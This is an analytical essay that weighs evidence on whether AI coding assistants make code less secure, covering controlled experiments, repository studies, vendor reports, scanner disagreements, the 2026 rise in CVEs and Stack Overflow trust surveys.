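Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours to work on a set of small programming problems. About 85% were students and the rest were professionals. They were randomly split into 33 who had access to OpenAI's Codex model and 14 who did not, though everyone could search the web. Because the split was random, any differences between the groups in experience, care or other traits that affect security are due to chance.

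The table shows the share of answers with no security mistake at all.

| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the file task, the program had to refuse any file outside `/safedir`. Codex often suggested a check like this:

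```python
if path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(path)
```

The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes the check because it starts with the right folder name, but it leads to a file outside that folder. Secure code works out the file's real location before checking the folder. People who did this either already knew how or found the method online, and Perry and colleagues suggest that those with the assistant may have searched less.

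The estimates are very uncertain because the control group had only 14 people. Across all five tasks, people with the assistant had about half the odds of writing a secure answer that people without it had, after adjusting for experience and student status (95% confidence interval: 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds). For someone who would write secure code half the time alone, that means about 35% of the time with the assistant, with a range of 22% to 50%. Perry and colleagues write in the abstract that the assistant group wrote "significantly less secure code", but this combined result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). None of the five tasks reaches the threshold individually after their correction for multiple tests.

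One of the significant results on a single type of mistake also looks doubtful. In the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code open to SQL injection. But the results table puts the second figure at 21%, or three people instead of one, and the gap between 36% and 21% could easily be due to chance.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for people who wrote insecure code without it. Only two people in the control group wrote insecure encryption code, so this comparison is weak evidence.

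### A shopping list in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list. They randomly assigned half the students an assistant that suggested code in the editor, much as Copilot did. The assistant used code-cushman-001, a less powerful model than the one Perry and colleagues used. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 handed in code.

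The assignment had many places where it was easy to make a mistake. For example, one function had to write an item's description into a block of memory whose maximum size appeared only near the top of the file. Three of the researchers read all the code without knowing which group had written it, and marked every weakness they found.

A study may find no significant difference between two groups just because it is too small, even if the groups do differ. Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new drug's side effects aren't much worse than the old one's. Their test starts from the assumption that the assisted group's flaw rate is more than 10% above the control group's, so that 10 flaws per 1,000 lines would become more than 11. If the data make that assumption implausible, the researchers can rule out an increase of that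 size.

For severe weaknesses per line, the test was statistically significant on functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance on functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). Among the latter functions, the assisted students' average rate was 22% lower than the unassisted students' rate. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that assistants "do not introduce new security risks", but the test can't show this because it still allows for a small increase.

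The result is slightly different when counted by function. The control group had 290 severe weaknesses in 139 functions that compiled, or 2.09 per function. The assisted group had 451 in 204 functions, or 2.21 per function. The rates are close, but the assisted students finished more functions and so produced 56% more severe weaknesses in total.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced each flaw in the assisted group's code to its source. The students had typed 60% of the lines and 63% of the flaws, and the rest came from the model's suggestions, which the students sometimes edited. The model's code therefore had about as many flaws per line as the students' own.

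### Why both 2022 results could be right

The two experiments tested different kinds of mistake. In most of Perry and colleagues' tasks, security depended on knowing one fact, such as which library is safe or how to resolve a path. A wrong suggestion presented confidently can stop a programmer from looking that fact up. In the C assignment, security depended on checking every pointer and every length. Students already did this badly without help, so an assistant had less room to make their code less secure. Perry and colleagues' C task showed no clear harm either.

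The tools also worked differently. Sandoval and colleagues limited each suggestion to a few lines, which appeared as the student typed. Perry and colleagues' participants asked for code in a separate window and could copy a whole answer. They also had two hours, while Sandoval's students had two weeks.

The two studies' numbers don't conflict much. Perry and colleagues' interval includes both a large loss of security and almost none. Sandoval and colleagues ruled out a rise of more than 10% on only one of their two measures of severe flaws, and they tested only one assignment and one old model.

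### Experiments with newer assistants

Asare and colleagues (2024) gave 25 students and professionals two C programming tasks. Code written with Copilot was more secure than code written without it on the harder task, and there was no difference on the easier one.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a much larger experiment with 159 programmers, mostly freelancers. They compared three groups of 53. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Each person extended a small Python website with registration, login and a list of links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

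Two researchers checked each working submission for five weaknesses and gave a point for each one it avoided. The average was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version.

| Weakness present | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
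| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Almost no participants prevented it, and only four mentioned trying to. Gemini seems to have helped most where a standard solution exists, such as a password-hashing function or a query placeholder. Veracode found a similar pattern when it tested models without human programmers.

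Jost and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups, but their estimates favour AI. With the paid version of Gemini, the odds of avoiding a weakness were 54% higher than without AI (95% interval 6% to 125%). This difference is significant on its own (p = 0.025), but not after correcting for comparisons between three pairs of groups (p = 0.065). The experiment is weak evidence that Gemini helped and fairly good evidence that it did no great harm on this task.

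Some of the difference could come from who remained in the analysis. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of the 189 participants, mostly for using the wrong AI tool or for using one in the group without AI. They scored only working submissions, which left 47 people without AI, 41 with free Gemini and 50 with the paid version. If one group lost more of its less careful programmers than the others did, its average would rise.

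The self-ratings also give less reason than Perry and colleagues' results to worry that AI makes people overconfident. On a seven-point scale, people rated the security of their work at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with the paid version. All three groups were far too confident, given that the average program had about three of the five weaknesses.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 freelance developers do one Java task with Copilot, which was running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox with permission, using a login system called OAuth. The researchers varied the order and which task each developer did with Copilot, so each task had 22 developers using Copilot and 22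 working without it.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 19 people without Copilot and 18 with it allowed outdated encryption or didn't specify a version. Nobody checked that the server's certificate matched its name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have impersonated the server. All the working OAuth programs lacked the same three protections.

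When everyone fails, an experiment can't show whether the assistant makes failure more likely. Counting individual mistakes gives a little more information. Copilot users made slightly fewer mistakes of some kinds. For example, two developers without Copilot sent the OAuth data over an unencrypted connection, and none with Copilot did. But the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Copilot had a much clearer effect on whether the code worked. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot finished a working program, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 people without it, in 62 minutes. Copilot thus doubled the number of working but insecure programs, even though it didn't make the average program less secure.

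Mousavi and colleagues told all participants that security would count, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption and 42% of the missing name checks, but did not mention the three missing OAuth protections. The experiment measured how participants used Copilot, so developers who routinely ask for such reviews could get better results than the participants did.

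Programmers with no experience of AI are becoming hard to find. *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain, describes itself as possibly one of the last chances to study developers with little such experience. All but one of Jost and colleagues' 159 participants named an AI tool they commonly used. A control group now consists mostly of people working without their usual tool, and they may do worse than people who never relied on one.

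### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

Experiments use small tasks and last hours or weeks. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied real projects over months in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. Their sample was 806 GitHub repositories that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by when a Cursor configuration file first appeared in the repository.

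They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, chosen for having the same main programming language and a similar pattern of activity over the previous months. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, scanner warnings rise by 50% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 15% in similar projects over the same months. The estimated effect is 1.50 / 1.15, or about 30% more warnings than the adopters would otherwise have had.

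In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines, with no significant change in the number of commits. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

He and colleagues counted warnings from the scanner SonarQube, combining security with reliability and maintainability, and gave no separate figure for each. In Liu and colleagues' scan of AI-signed commits, security made up less than 5% of all issues. If the proportion is similar in He and colleagues' data, security warnings could have doubled or disappeared without much effect on the total.

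It is also unclear whether the average line of code got worse. He and colleagues fitted a second model to estimate how a project's size, development speed and warnings affect one another from month to month. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by 9%. They conclude that much of the rise in warnings came from having more code, but that can't be the full explanation, because the first comparison already adjusts for the number of lines.

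The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. Matching on past activity makes this more plausible, but a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would add code and warnings anyway. Projects in both groups may also have used other AI tools, so the study does not compare AI use with no AI use. Of the 806 adopters, 382 had files suggesting that they might use other AI tools, and the comparison projects could have used them too. But the results were stronger in projects where Cursor users made most of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause.

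### The same functions written by people and by models

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human and AI versions of 507,044 Python and Java functions. They took the human versions, along with programmers' short descriptions of them, from nearly 17,000 GitHub projects. ChatGPT's versions came from an existing dataset, and the researchers had two other models write their own from the same descriptions. They scanned all the versions with Semgrep.

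| Author | Python functions flagged | Average lines | Java functions flagged | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 12.7 | 3.0% | 13.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.0% | 6.9 | 8.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 5.2 | 19.6% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 4.5 | 6.1% | 6.1 |

Human code had the lowest rate by function in both languages, although Qwen almost matched it in Python. Because the models wrote much shorter functions, the gap between Qwen and human code in Python was much larger by line, with about 27 security findings per 1,000 lines for Qwen and about 7 for human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a later comparison that adds C, also found that AI-written functions were about half as long as human ones.

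The comparison also depends on which types of weakness are counted. Half the findings in human Python code concern a failure to check for unusual conditions. Without that type, ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's Python code has about three times as many findings as human code, and Qwen's has twice as many. Qwen's Java code has about 80% more findings than human code, but only about 20% more if active debugging code and possible leaks through log files are left out. DeepSeek's Java code is far worse than human code either way.

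Giving people and models the same description avoids the common problem of comparing code written for different functions, but the two worked under very unequal conditions. The programmers knew their project and could call its existing functions, and other people may have reviewed or repaired their code before the researchers collected it. The models were given only a description and the function's first line, and nobody corrected their first attempt. These differences could explain part of the gap in command injection, which Semgrep reported 13,419 times in ChatGPT's Python code and 2,243 times in the human code. A model without access to a project's safe helper function may write code that runs the system command directly.

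Cotroneo and colleagues also didn't test whether the AI versions worked. Their results are good evidence that these three models, used without context or review, wrote code with more scanner warnings than finished human code. The results are weaker evidence about programmers who use an assistant, and provide little evidence about current models.

### CodeRabbit's 1.57 and Apiiro's tenfold rise

CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (December 2025) examined 320 open-source pull requests that credited an AI tool and 150 that CodeRabbit classed as human. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*, the AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the human group's 6.45. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews code, so it benefits if customers believe that AI-written code needs more review.

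TechRadar gives the report's ratio for all security issues as 1.57. The figure of 2.74 that some articles quote from the same report for security in general must therefore describe a narrower category.

CodeRabbit counts issues per 100 pull requests, not per line. If the AI pull requests had 1.57 times as much code, that alone could explain the security ratio, even if the code was of the same quality. Some pull requests in the human group may also have been written with AI, since B2B News' *CodeRabbit report links AI-generated code to higher error rates* (2025) describes them as only "likely written without AI assistance".

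Apiiro sells software for managing security risks in code. The headline of its *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) suggests that AI users write four times as much code with ten times as many vulnerabilities. According to IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos but creating timebombs* (2025), the research covered thousands of repositories from Fortune 50 companies, and AI-written code was producing 10,000 new security findings a month by June 2025.

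The tenfold figure in TechRadar's *AI is creating code faster* compares June 2025 with December 2024, not AI users with other developers. If 5% of developers had used AI in December and 50% in June, and each user's code had produced the same number of findings throughout, the total from AI-assisted code would have risen tenfold without the code becoming less secure.

The "4x" does compare AI users with their colleagues, who produced a third to a quarter as many commits. But the tenfold figure has a different baseline, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how many more flaws AI code has per change. Apiiro also published another tenfold figure in February 2025, in *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025), for the number of APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) that lacked permission and input checks.

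IT Brew also reports that the AI users made more commits but opened fewer pull requests. Each pull request would then contain more changes, which could make review harder. This may be a security risk separate from the risk that a model writes worse code.

### What else differs between the groups

A confounder is something that differs between two groups and also affects the result. In comparisons of existing code, the type of task is an important one. Suppose that 10% of changes to login or database code introduce a flaw, and 1% of other changes do, whoever writes them. If 40% of AI changes and 10% of human changes touch the sensitive code, the flaw rates are:

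**AI: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%**

**Human: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%**

AI code would appear more than twice as risky, even though AI and people were equally skilled. If people kept the sensitive work for themselves, the error would instead make AI look safer than it is.

Project age can mislead in a similar way. Half of the Cursor projects were less than a year and a half old, and half had three contributors or fewer. Young projects add a lot of new code and may have nobody to review it, while developers on older projects have had years to find and fix mistakes. Comparing AI code from young projects with human code from old ones would partly measure these differences between the projects.

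Less experienced developers also tend to write less secure code. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, about five more years of programming raised the odds of avoiding a weakness by 23% in their results table but 43% in their text. Daniotti found that people new to GitHub used AI for a larger share of their code than experienced users did. If a study doesn't account for experience, beginners' mistakes may therefore look like an effect of AI.

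Larger changes contain more flaws because they contain more code. Counting flaws per line only partly corrects for this, because AI tools may use fewer lines for the same function, as in Cotroneo and colleagues' data, or may add unnecessary ones. Neither flaws per line nor flaws per pull request suits every purpose. A company that wants to know its total risk, for example, needs to count all its flaws, including those in code it would never have written without AI.

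Many repository studies include unlabelled AI code in the human group, which usually makes the difference look smaller. This could affect CodeRabbit's comparison and any other that uses recent unlabelled code. Cotroneo and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their human-written functions come from a collection published in 2019, but the AI models in their comparison date from 2023 and 2024.

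## Can security results be compared between tools and between years?

Published flaw rates rarely allow a fair comparison between AI tools or between years, because they depend on what researchers count, which scanner they use and which models they include. Total flaw counts are even harder to compare, because developers now produce much more code and people have become better at finding flaws.

### One set of commits, several rankings

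Liu and colleagues scanned signed commits covering five tools, and the tools rank differently depending on the unit of counting. The last column of the table shows issues per commit divided by the share of commits with at least one issue.

| Tool | Commits with any issue | Issues per commit | Security issues per commit | Issues per affected commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 7.5% | 1.30 | 0.045 | 17 |
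| Claude | 11.5% | 1.95 | 0.103 | 17 |
| Cursor | 10.9% | 1.59 | 0.090 | 15 |
| Gemini | 14.8% | 1.39 | 0.062 | 9 |
| Devin | 9.4% | 0.89 | 0.043 | 9 |

Gemini has the highest share of commits with an issue, and Copilot has the lowest. Claude has the most issues per commit, Gemini ranks third and Devin has the fewest. Gemini's commits have issues more often than Claude's, but its affected commits contain only about half as many issues as Claude's.

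Claude also has the most security issues, about one for every ten commits, more than twice the rate for Copilot or Devin. Liu and colleagues don't give the share of each tool's commits that had a security issue, so a few very flawed commits could account for much of the gap. The percentages imply about 30,100 affected commits, but the study's total is 27,677, so the last column is approximate.

Commit size alone could produce differences like these. Suppose an agent writes a 1,000-line feature with six issues. If the developer saves it as one commit, 100% of the commits have an issue, with six issues per commit. If the developer splits the same code into ten commits, and the issues fall in three of them, 30% of the commits have an issue, with an average of 0.6 issues per commit. The comparison of the five tools does not adjust for commit size.

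The tools are also used for different work. Bug fixes make up nearly half of Devin's commits, and a fix often changes only a few lines, which may help explain Devin's low rates. The most common security warning, about joining file paths, occurs only in JavaScript and TypeScript, so a tool popular with web developers would collect more of these warnings even if its code were no worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that usage and context may explain the differences, and advise developers not to expect switching tools to solve the problem.

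### Two scanners on the same 1,080 programs

Studies of different tools often use different scanners. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tests how much this matters by running Semgrep and CodeQL on the same AI-written code and comparing both with human judgement.

GPT-4o wrote code for 108 Python tasks, ten times each, and revised each program after reviewing its first attempt. Each task was designed to test for one type of weakness. One reviewer checked all 1,080 programs for that weakness, and another independently checked one program per task. The two reviewers almost always agreed.

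| | Programs judged secure | Flawed programs caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 61% | – | – |
| Semgrep | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 80% | 34% | 67% |
| Only where both gave a warning | – | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep's total is nearly right, but only because its errors cancel out. About 420 programs were flawed. Semgrep flagged about 430, but only about 225 of those were flawed. The other 205 or so were false alarms, and it missed about 195 flawed programs. Some of the false alarms may be real flaws of another type, since the reviewers looked only for the weakness each task targeted.

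Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep's verdict matched the reviewers' on 65% of programs and CodeQL's on 61%. A scanner that never gave a warning would also have been right 61% of the time. The other figures in the study imply an accuracy of 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, so it isn't clear which was more accurate overall.

If one team tested a tool with Semgrep and another tested a second tool with CodeQL, they could report flaw rates of 40% and 20% even if both tools had written the same programs. The second tool would then look twice as safe as the first.

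Even together, the two scanners caught only about 58% of the flawed programs. One program they missed was supposed to redirect users only to `example.com`. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` could pass its check, but a browser treats `example.com` as a username and goes to `evil.com`.

Other comparisons also find large gaps between scanners. In *SecDrift* (2026), the Python scanner Bandit flagged 515 programs. Semgrep flagged 363 of these and no others, so a study using Semgrep alone would have reported a 30% lower flaw rate.

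Scanners can even give conflicting results on whether a change helped. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code from an ordinary assistant with code from one set up to write securely. CodeQL found fewer types of weakness in the second group (29 instead of 37), while the scanner Snyk Code found more (12 instead of 10). Because these figures count types of weakness, they don't show how many flaws there were. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that techniques for making AI code more secure also ranked differently depending on how the code was checked.

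Sometimes a scanner has no rule for a weakness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) aimed to test for MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, but CodeQL covered only some of them. A count of zero can therefore mean either that the code didn't have the weakness or that the scanner couldn't detect it.

Scanner makers also add, remove and rewrite rules between versions, and a single rule can greatly change the number of issues found. In Liu and colleagues' data, the rule about joining file paths produced 38% of the security issues, so if Semgrep dropped that rule, a repeat of the study on the same commits would find 38% fewer.

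Exploit tests measure whether attacks succeed, while scanners flag code that looks risky. The results can differ widely. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the scanner Semgrep checked four WordPress plugins that each had a known vulnerability. It missed all four vulnerabilities and reported 19 other issues, though better rules might have found more. Scanner warnings and exploit test results therefore can't be combined into a single trend.

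### Changing models and leaked tasks

Results for a given model go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from the AI research group Epoch AI. The model led Veracode's ranking in late July, and Veracode was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

Academic studies take much longer to appear. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed 33 studies from 2025 on language models and code, most of them about security. Of these, 16 used models from the GPT-4 family and 13 used GPT-3.5, while only two used OpenAI's reasoning models. Their own experiment, published in 2026, used a model from 2024. Such studies are still useful for learning about scanners, but they provide little evidence of how secure current models' code is.

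Product names don't show these changes. Liu and colleagues use "Claude" for all model versions of Claude Code, and their other four names also combine every version of a tool. "Copilot" meant a completion tool in 2021 and now includes an agent. If Copilot's flaw rate fell from one year to the next, the cause could be a better model, a new way of working or a different group of users.

Reusing the same test creates another problem, because its tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Of the nine studies on AI-written code in Firouzi and Ghafari's review, five used the public task sets SecurityEval (2022), LLMSecEval (2023) or both. Newer models may have been trained on these tasks and their published solutions, which would raise their scores without making their other code more secure. Training on leaked insecure answers could instead lower their scores. This does not prove that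 leakage changed the five studies' results, but Endor Labs found that a model had memorised some of the public fixes that Endor's test is based on.

New tasks would avoid the leak, but their scores couldn't be compared directly with earlier ones. Researchers can still compare old and new models by running both on the new tasks, as long as the old models are still available.

### What Veracode's flat average can show

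Veracode's test avoids several of these problems because it gives every model the same kind of task and uses the company's own scanner throughout. In a post about the 2026 report, Veracode calls the method consistent enough "to make the trend data genuinely reliable". The average pass rate was 55% in the 2025 report and 56% in July 2026.

That average would barely move even if new models were far better. It covers more than 100 models tracked since the programme began, and Veracode tested only 11 new ones for the 2026 edition. Suppose 100 earlier models averaged 55% and all 11 new ones scored 100%. The combined average would be:

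**(100 × 55% + 11 × 100%) / 111 = 59%**

The new models' own scores are better evidence. Veracode has published scores for three of the 11 new models and a range for six more, which is enough to place the average of all 11 between 54% and 57%. The typical new model was therefore not much better at these tasks than earlier models.

The average also counts every model equally, however many people use it. If nine rarely used models scored 50% and one popular model scored 70%, the average would be 52%. But if developers got 80% of their AI-written code from the popular model, the pass rate weighted by use would be 66%. The average can also stay flat while scores change sharply from one model to the next, as they did between successive OpenAI models.

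The choice of tasks also limits the average. Half of the tasks test for cross-site scripting and log injection, where the average pass rate is about 14%. If models passed every task in the other half but did not improve on these two weaknesses, the average across all four would rise only from 49% to 57%.

Small changes within the results are no more informative. Veracode describes Java as the only language with a "clear, consistent upward trend", but Java's pass rate rose only from 29% to 30%.

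The flat average is good evidence that new models, on average, still make these four mistakes about as often as older ones when nobody mentions security. It does not show whether the code developers release has become more or less secure, or how many flaws it contains in total. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the failure rate stayed the same while the amount of AI-written code grew enormously.

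### Volume, flaw rate and discovery

The number of flaws that people find in a year depends on three things:

**flaws found = code written × flaws per unit of code × chance of discovery**

In this invented example, developers write three times as much code in the second year, and nothing else changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 10 million | 30 million |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 2 | 2 |
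| Flaws written | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Share found that year | 5% | 5% |
| Flaws found | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The total amount of insecure code triples, although the average line is as secure as before. A headline about the tripling would be correct but would mislead readers about the code's quality.

Other changes could produce the same total of 3,000, so the total alone doesn't show which change happened. Developers could write 10 million lines again while better tools raised the share of flaws found from 5% to 15%. Or the code could become twice as secure, with one flaw per 1,000 lines, while developers wrote 30 million lines and people found 10% of the flaws.

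The formula also has to include old code, because people keep finding flaws in programs written years earlier. If a new tool makes those flaws easier to find, the number found will rise even if nobody writes new code.

Veracode's test keeps the number of tasks and the method of detection fixed, so it measures only the rate of flaws. The number of CVEs also depends on how much code is written and how likely flaws are to be discovered, and both changed sharply in 2026.

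### How much more code is there?

GitHub's yearly report on site activity, *Octoverse* (2026), gave record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of one or more commits). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), 110 million pull requests in September began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March. The share that began this way rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply that total pull requests probably more than doubled in six months.

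Commits grew even faster over a longer period. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that monthly commits rose sixfold in one year, to 7.4 billion.

The 7.4 billion figure can't be compared with GitHub's previous yearly report, because the two reports must be counting different things. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted nearly 100 million commits in August 2025, a record at the time. But a sixfold rise to 7.4 billion implies about 1.2 billion a month a year earlier, more than ten times that record. Only the sixfold figure is usable, not the far larger increase that comparing the two reports would give.

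Even that figure measures activity, not lines of code. Agents may split their work into more commits than people do, and developers abandon many projects before anyone uses them. Still, with growth this large, the total number of flaws is very likely rising unless flaws per commit have fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level. None of the evidence on flaw rates suggests a fall that large.

### AI bug hunting and the rise in CVEs

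The number of published vulnerabilities also rose steeply in 2026, as Epoch AI's monthly counts show.

| Month | CVEs published |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,009 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 |

November 2025 was an unusually quiet month. The latest figure is a little more than four times the 2025 average of about 4,000 a month. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by November 18.

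Changes in record-keeping explain much of the increase in CVE records in early 2026. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. GitHub had expanded its team and was assigning CVE numbers to old advisories that had only GitHub's own number. VulnCheck, a company that assigns numbers to vulnerabilities nobody else has claimed, increased its count from 26 records to 837. Gamblin concluded that software had not suddenly become less secure.

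At that point, AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of the total. Gamblin expected about 65,600 CVEs for the whole year, including 5,593 in November. The actual November count was three times as high, so the explanation for the first four months can't account for most of what followed.

AI bug hunting is probably the main reason for the later rise. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major software makers and open-source projects, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, published about 2,500 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in July, five times their monthly record from before the announcement. Epoch AI adds that greater interest in looking for bugs may have contributed.

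Individual products show the same jump. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier. A Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11 in the equivalent 2025 update, and Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433. Chrome's director of engineering attributed the scale and speed of discovery to better AI models and Google's investment in using them.

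A nearly fortyfold increase in one year is far too large to come from new code alone. Oracle's products and Chrome also contain a great deal of code from before AI coding tools existed. Firefox is the clearest example, since Gamblin describes 271 of the bugs that an Anthropic model found there as "legacy" bugs. An old human mistake found by AI raises the CVE total just as a new mistake made by an AI tool would.

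Éireann Leverett of FIRST, an international association of security response teams, also told SecurityBrief that the surge comes from a greater ability to find flaws, not from less secure software. This explanation is convincing, but flaws per line of code could also have risen by a smaller amount, which the surge would hide.

The number of vulnerabilities published also depends on how quickly people can check and process reports. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip in the numbers often means staff were ill or on holiday. The size of the rise also depends on the source. Google's count, reported in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026), rose 2.1-fold, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, while Epoch AI's count rose 2.9-fold over the same months.

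Counting only exploited vulnerabilities would leave out most of the harmless ones, but the evidence from these counts is mixed. Claims Journal found no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by late July. Google counted 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. CyberScoop (2026) reports that vulnerabilities found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026. These numbers also depend on how active attackers are, and AI can help attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack.

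Dividing CVEs by commits does not give a meaningful flaw rate, because the two counts cover different code. Most of the flaws in 2026's commits have yet to be found. Commits grew sixfold and monthly CVEs about fourfold, so the ratio fell by roughly a third, but this does not show that newer code has fewer flaws per commit. A meaningful rate would group vulnerabilities by the year the faulty code was written, and compare years whose code had been searched for equally long with equally good tools.

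## Has developers' trust in AI coding tools fallen?

Trust in AI coding tools probably fell between 2024 and 2025, but by less than the best-known figures suggest. Those figures come from the annual developer survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which reported that trust in the accuracy of AI output dropped from 43% to 33%. However, only people who used AI tools answered that question in 2024, while people who didn't use them also answered it in 2025. The site replaced the question in 2026, so its surveys can't show whether trust has kept falling.

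### The Stack Overflow series

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools now | 44% | 62% | 79% | New question |
| Favourable towards using them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 42% | 43% | 33% | New question |
| Distrust it | 27% | 30% | 46% | New question |
| Answers to the attitude question | – | 45,873 | 33,412 | 14,428 |
| Answers to the trust question | – | 37,302 | 33,244 | 14,304 |
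| Responses to the whole survey | About 90,000 | 65,437 | About 49,000 | 30,903 |

The 2023 percentages come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), except the one for distrust, which comes from Wright (2023), in *Developers*. For later years, the figures are sums of the percentages for individual answers in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The company usually gives distrust in 2024 as 31%, but the percentages for the two distrust answers add up to 30.4%.

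Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their development workflow. Respondents could say they highly or somewhat trusted it, highly or somewhat distrusted it, or neither trusted nor distrusted it. The published 2025 results list only the first four answers, which add up to 78%, so the remaining 22% presumably chose the neutral one. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes a neutral option as new in 2025, but 27% of respondents chose one in 2024.

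The attitude question in those two years began "How favorable is your stance on using AI tools". The answer options ranged from very favourable to very unfavourable, plus "indifferent" and "unsure".

The survey asked about use with the question "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The wording stayed the same until 2025, when three answers replaced "yes": daily, weekly, and monthly or infrequently. Someone who opens a chatbot every few months might have answered "no" in 2024 and "infrequently" in 2025, so some of the year's growth could come from the new answers. The infrequent group was 13.7% of respondents, and without it the share using AI tools in 2025 would be 65% instead of 79%. The 84% in many news reports also includes people who only planned to use AI.

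### Three trust figures for 2025

Stack Overflow has published three different figures for the share of developers who trusted AI output in 2025: 33%, 29% and 31%. The 33% is the rounded sum of the 3.1% who highly trusted it and the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports the 29% as a fall from "40% in previous years". Both figures most likely include only the people who somewhat trusted the output, with the decimals cut off. That group was 40.3% of respondents in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025.

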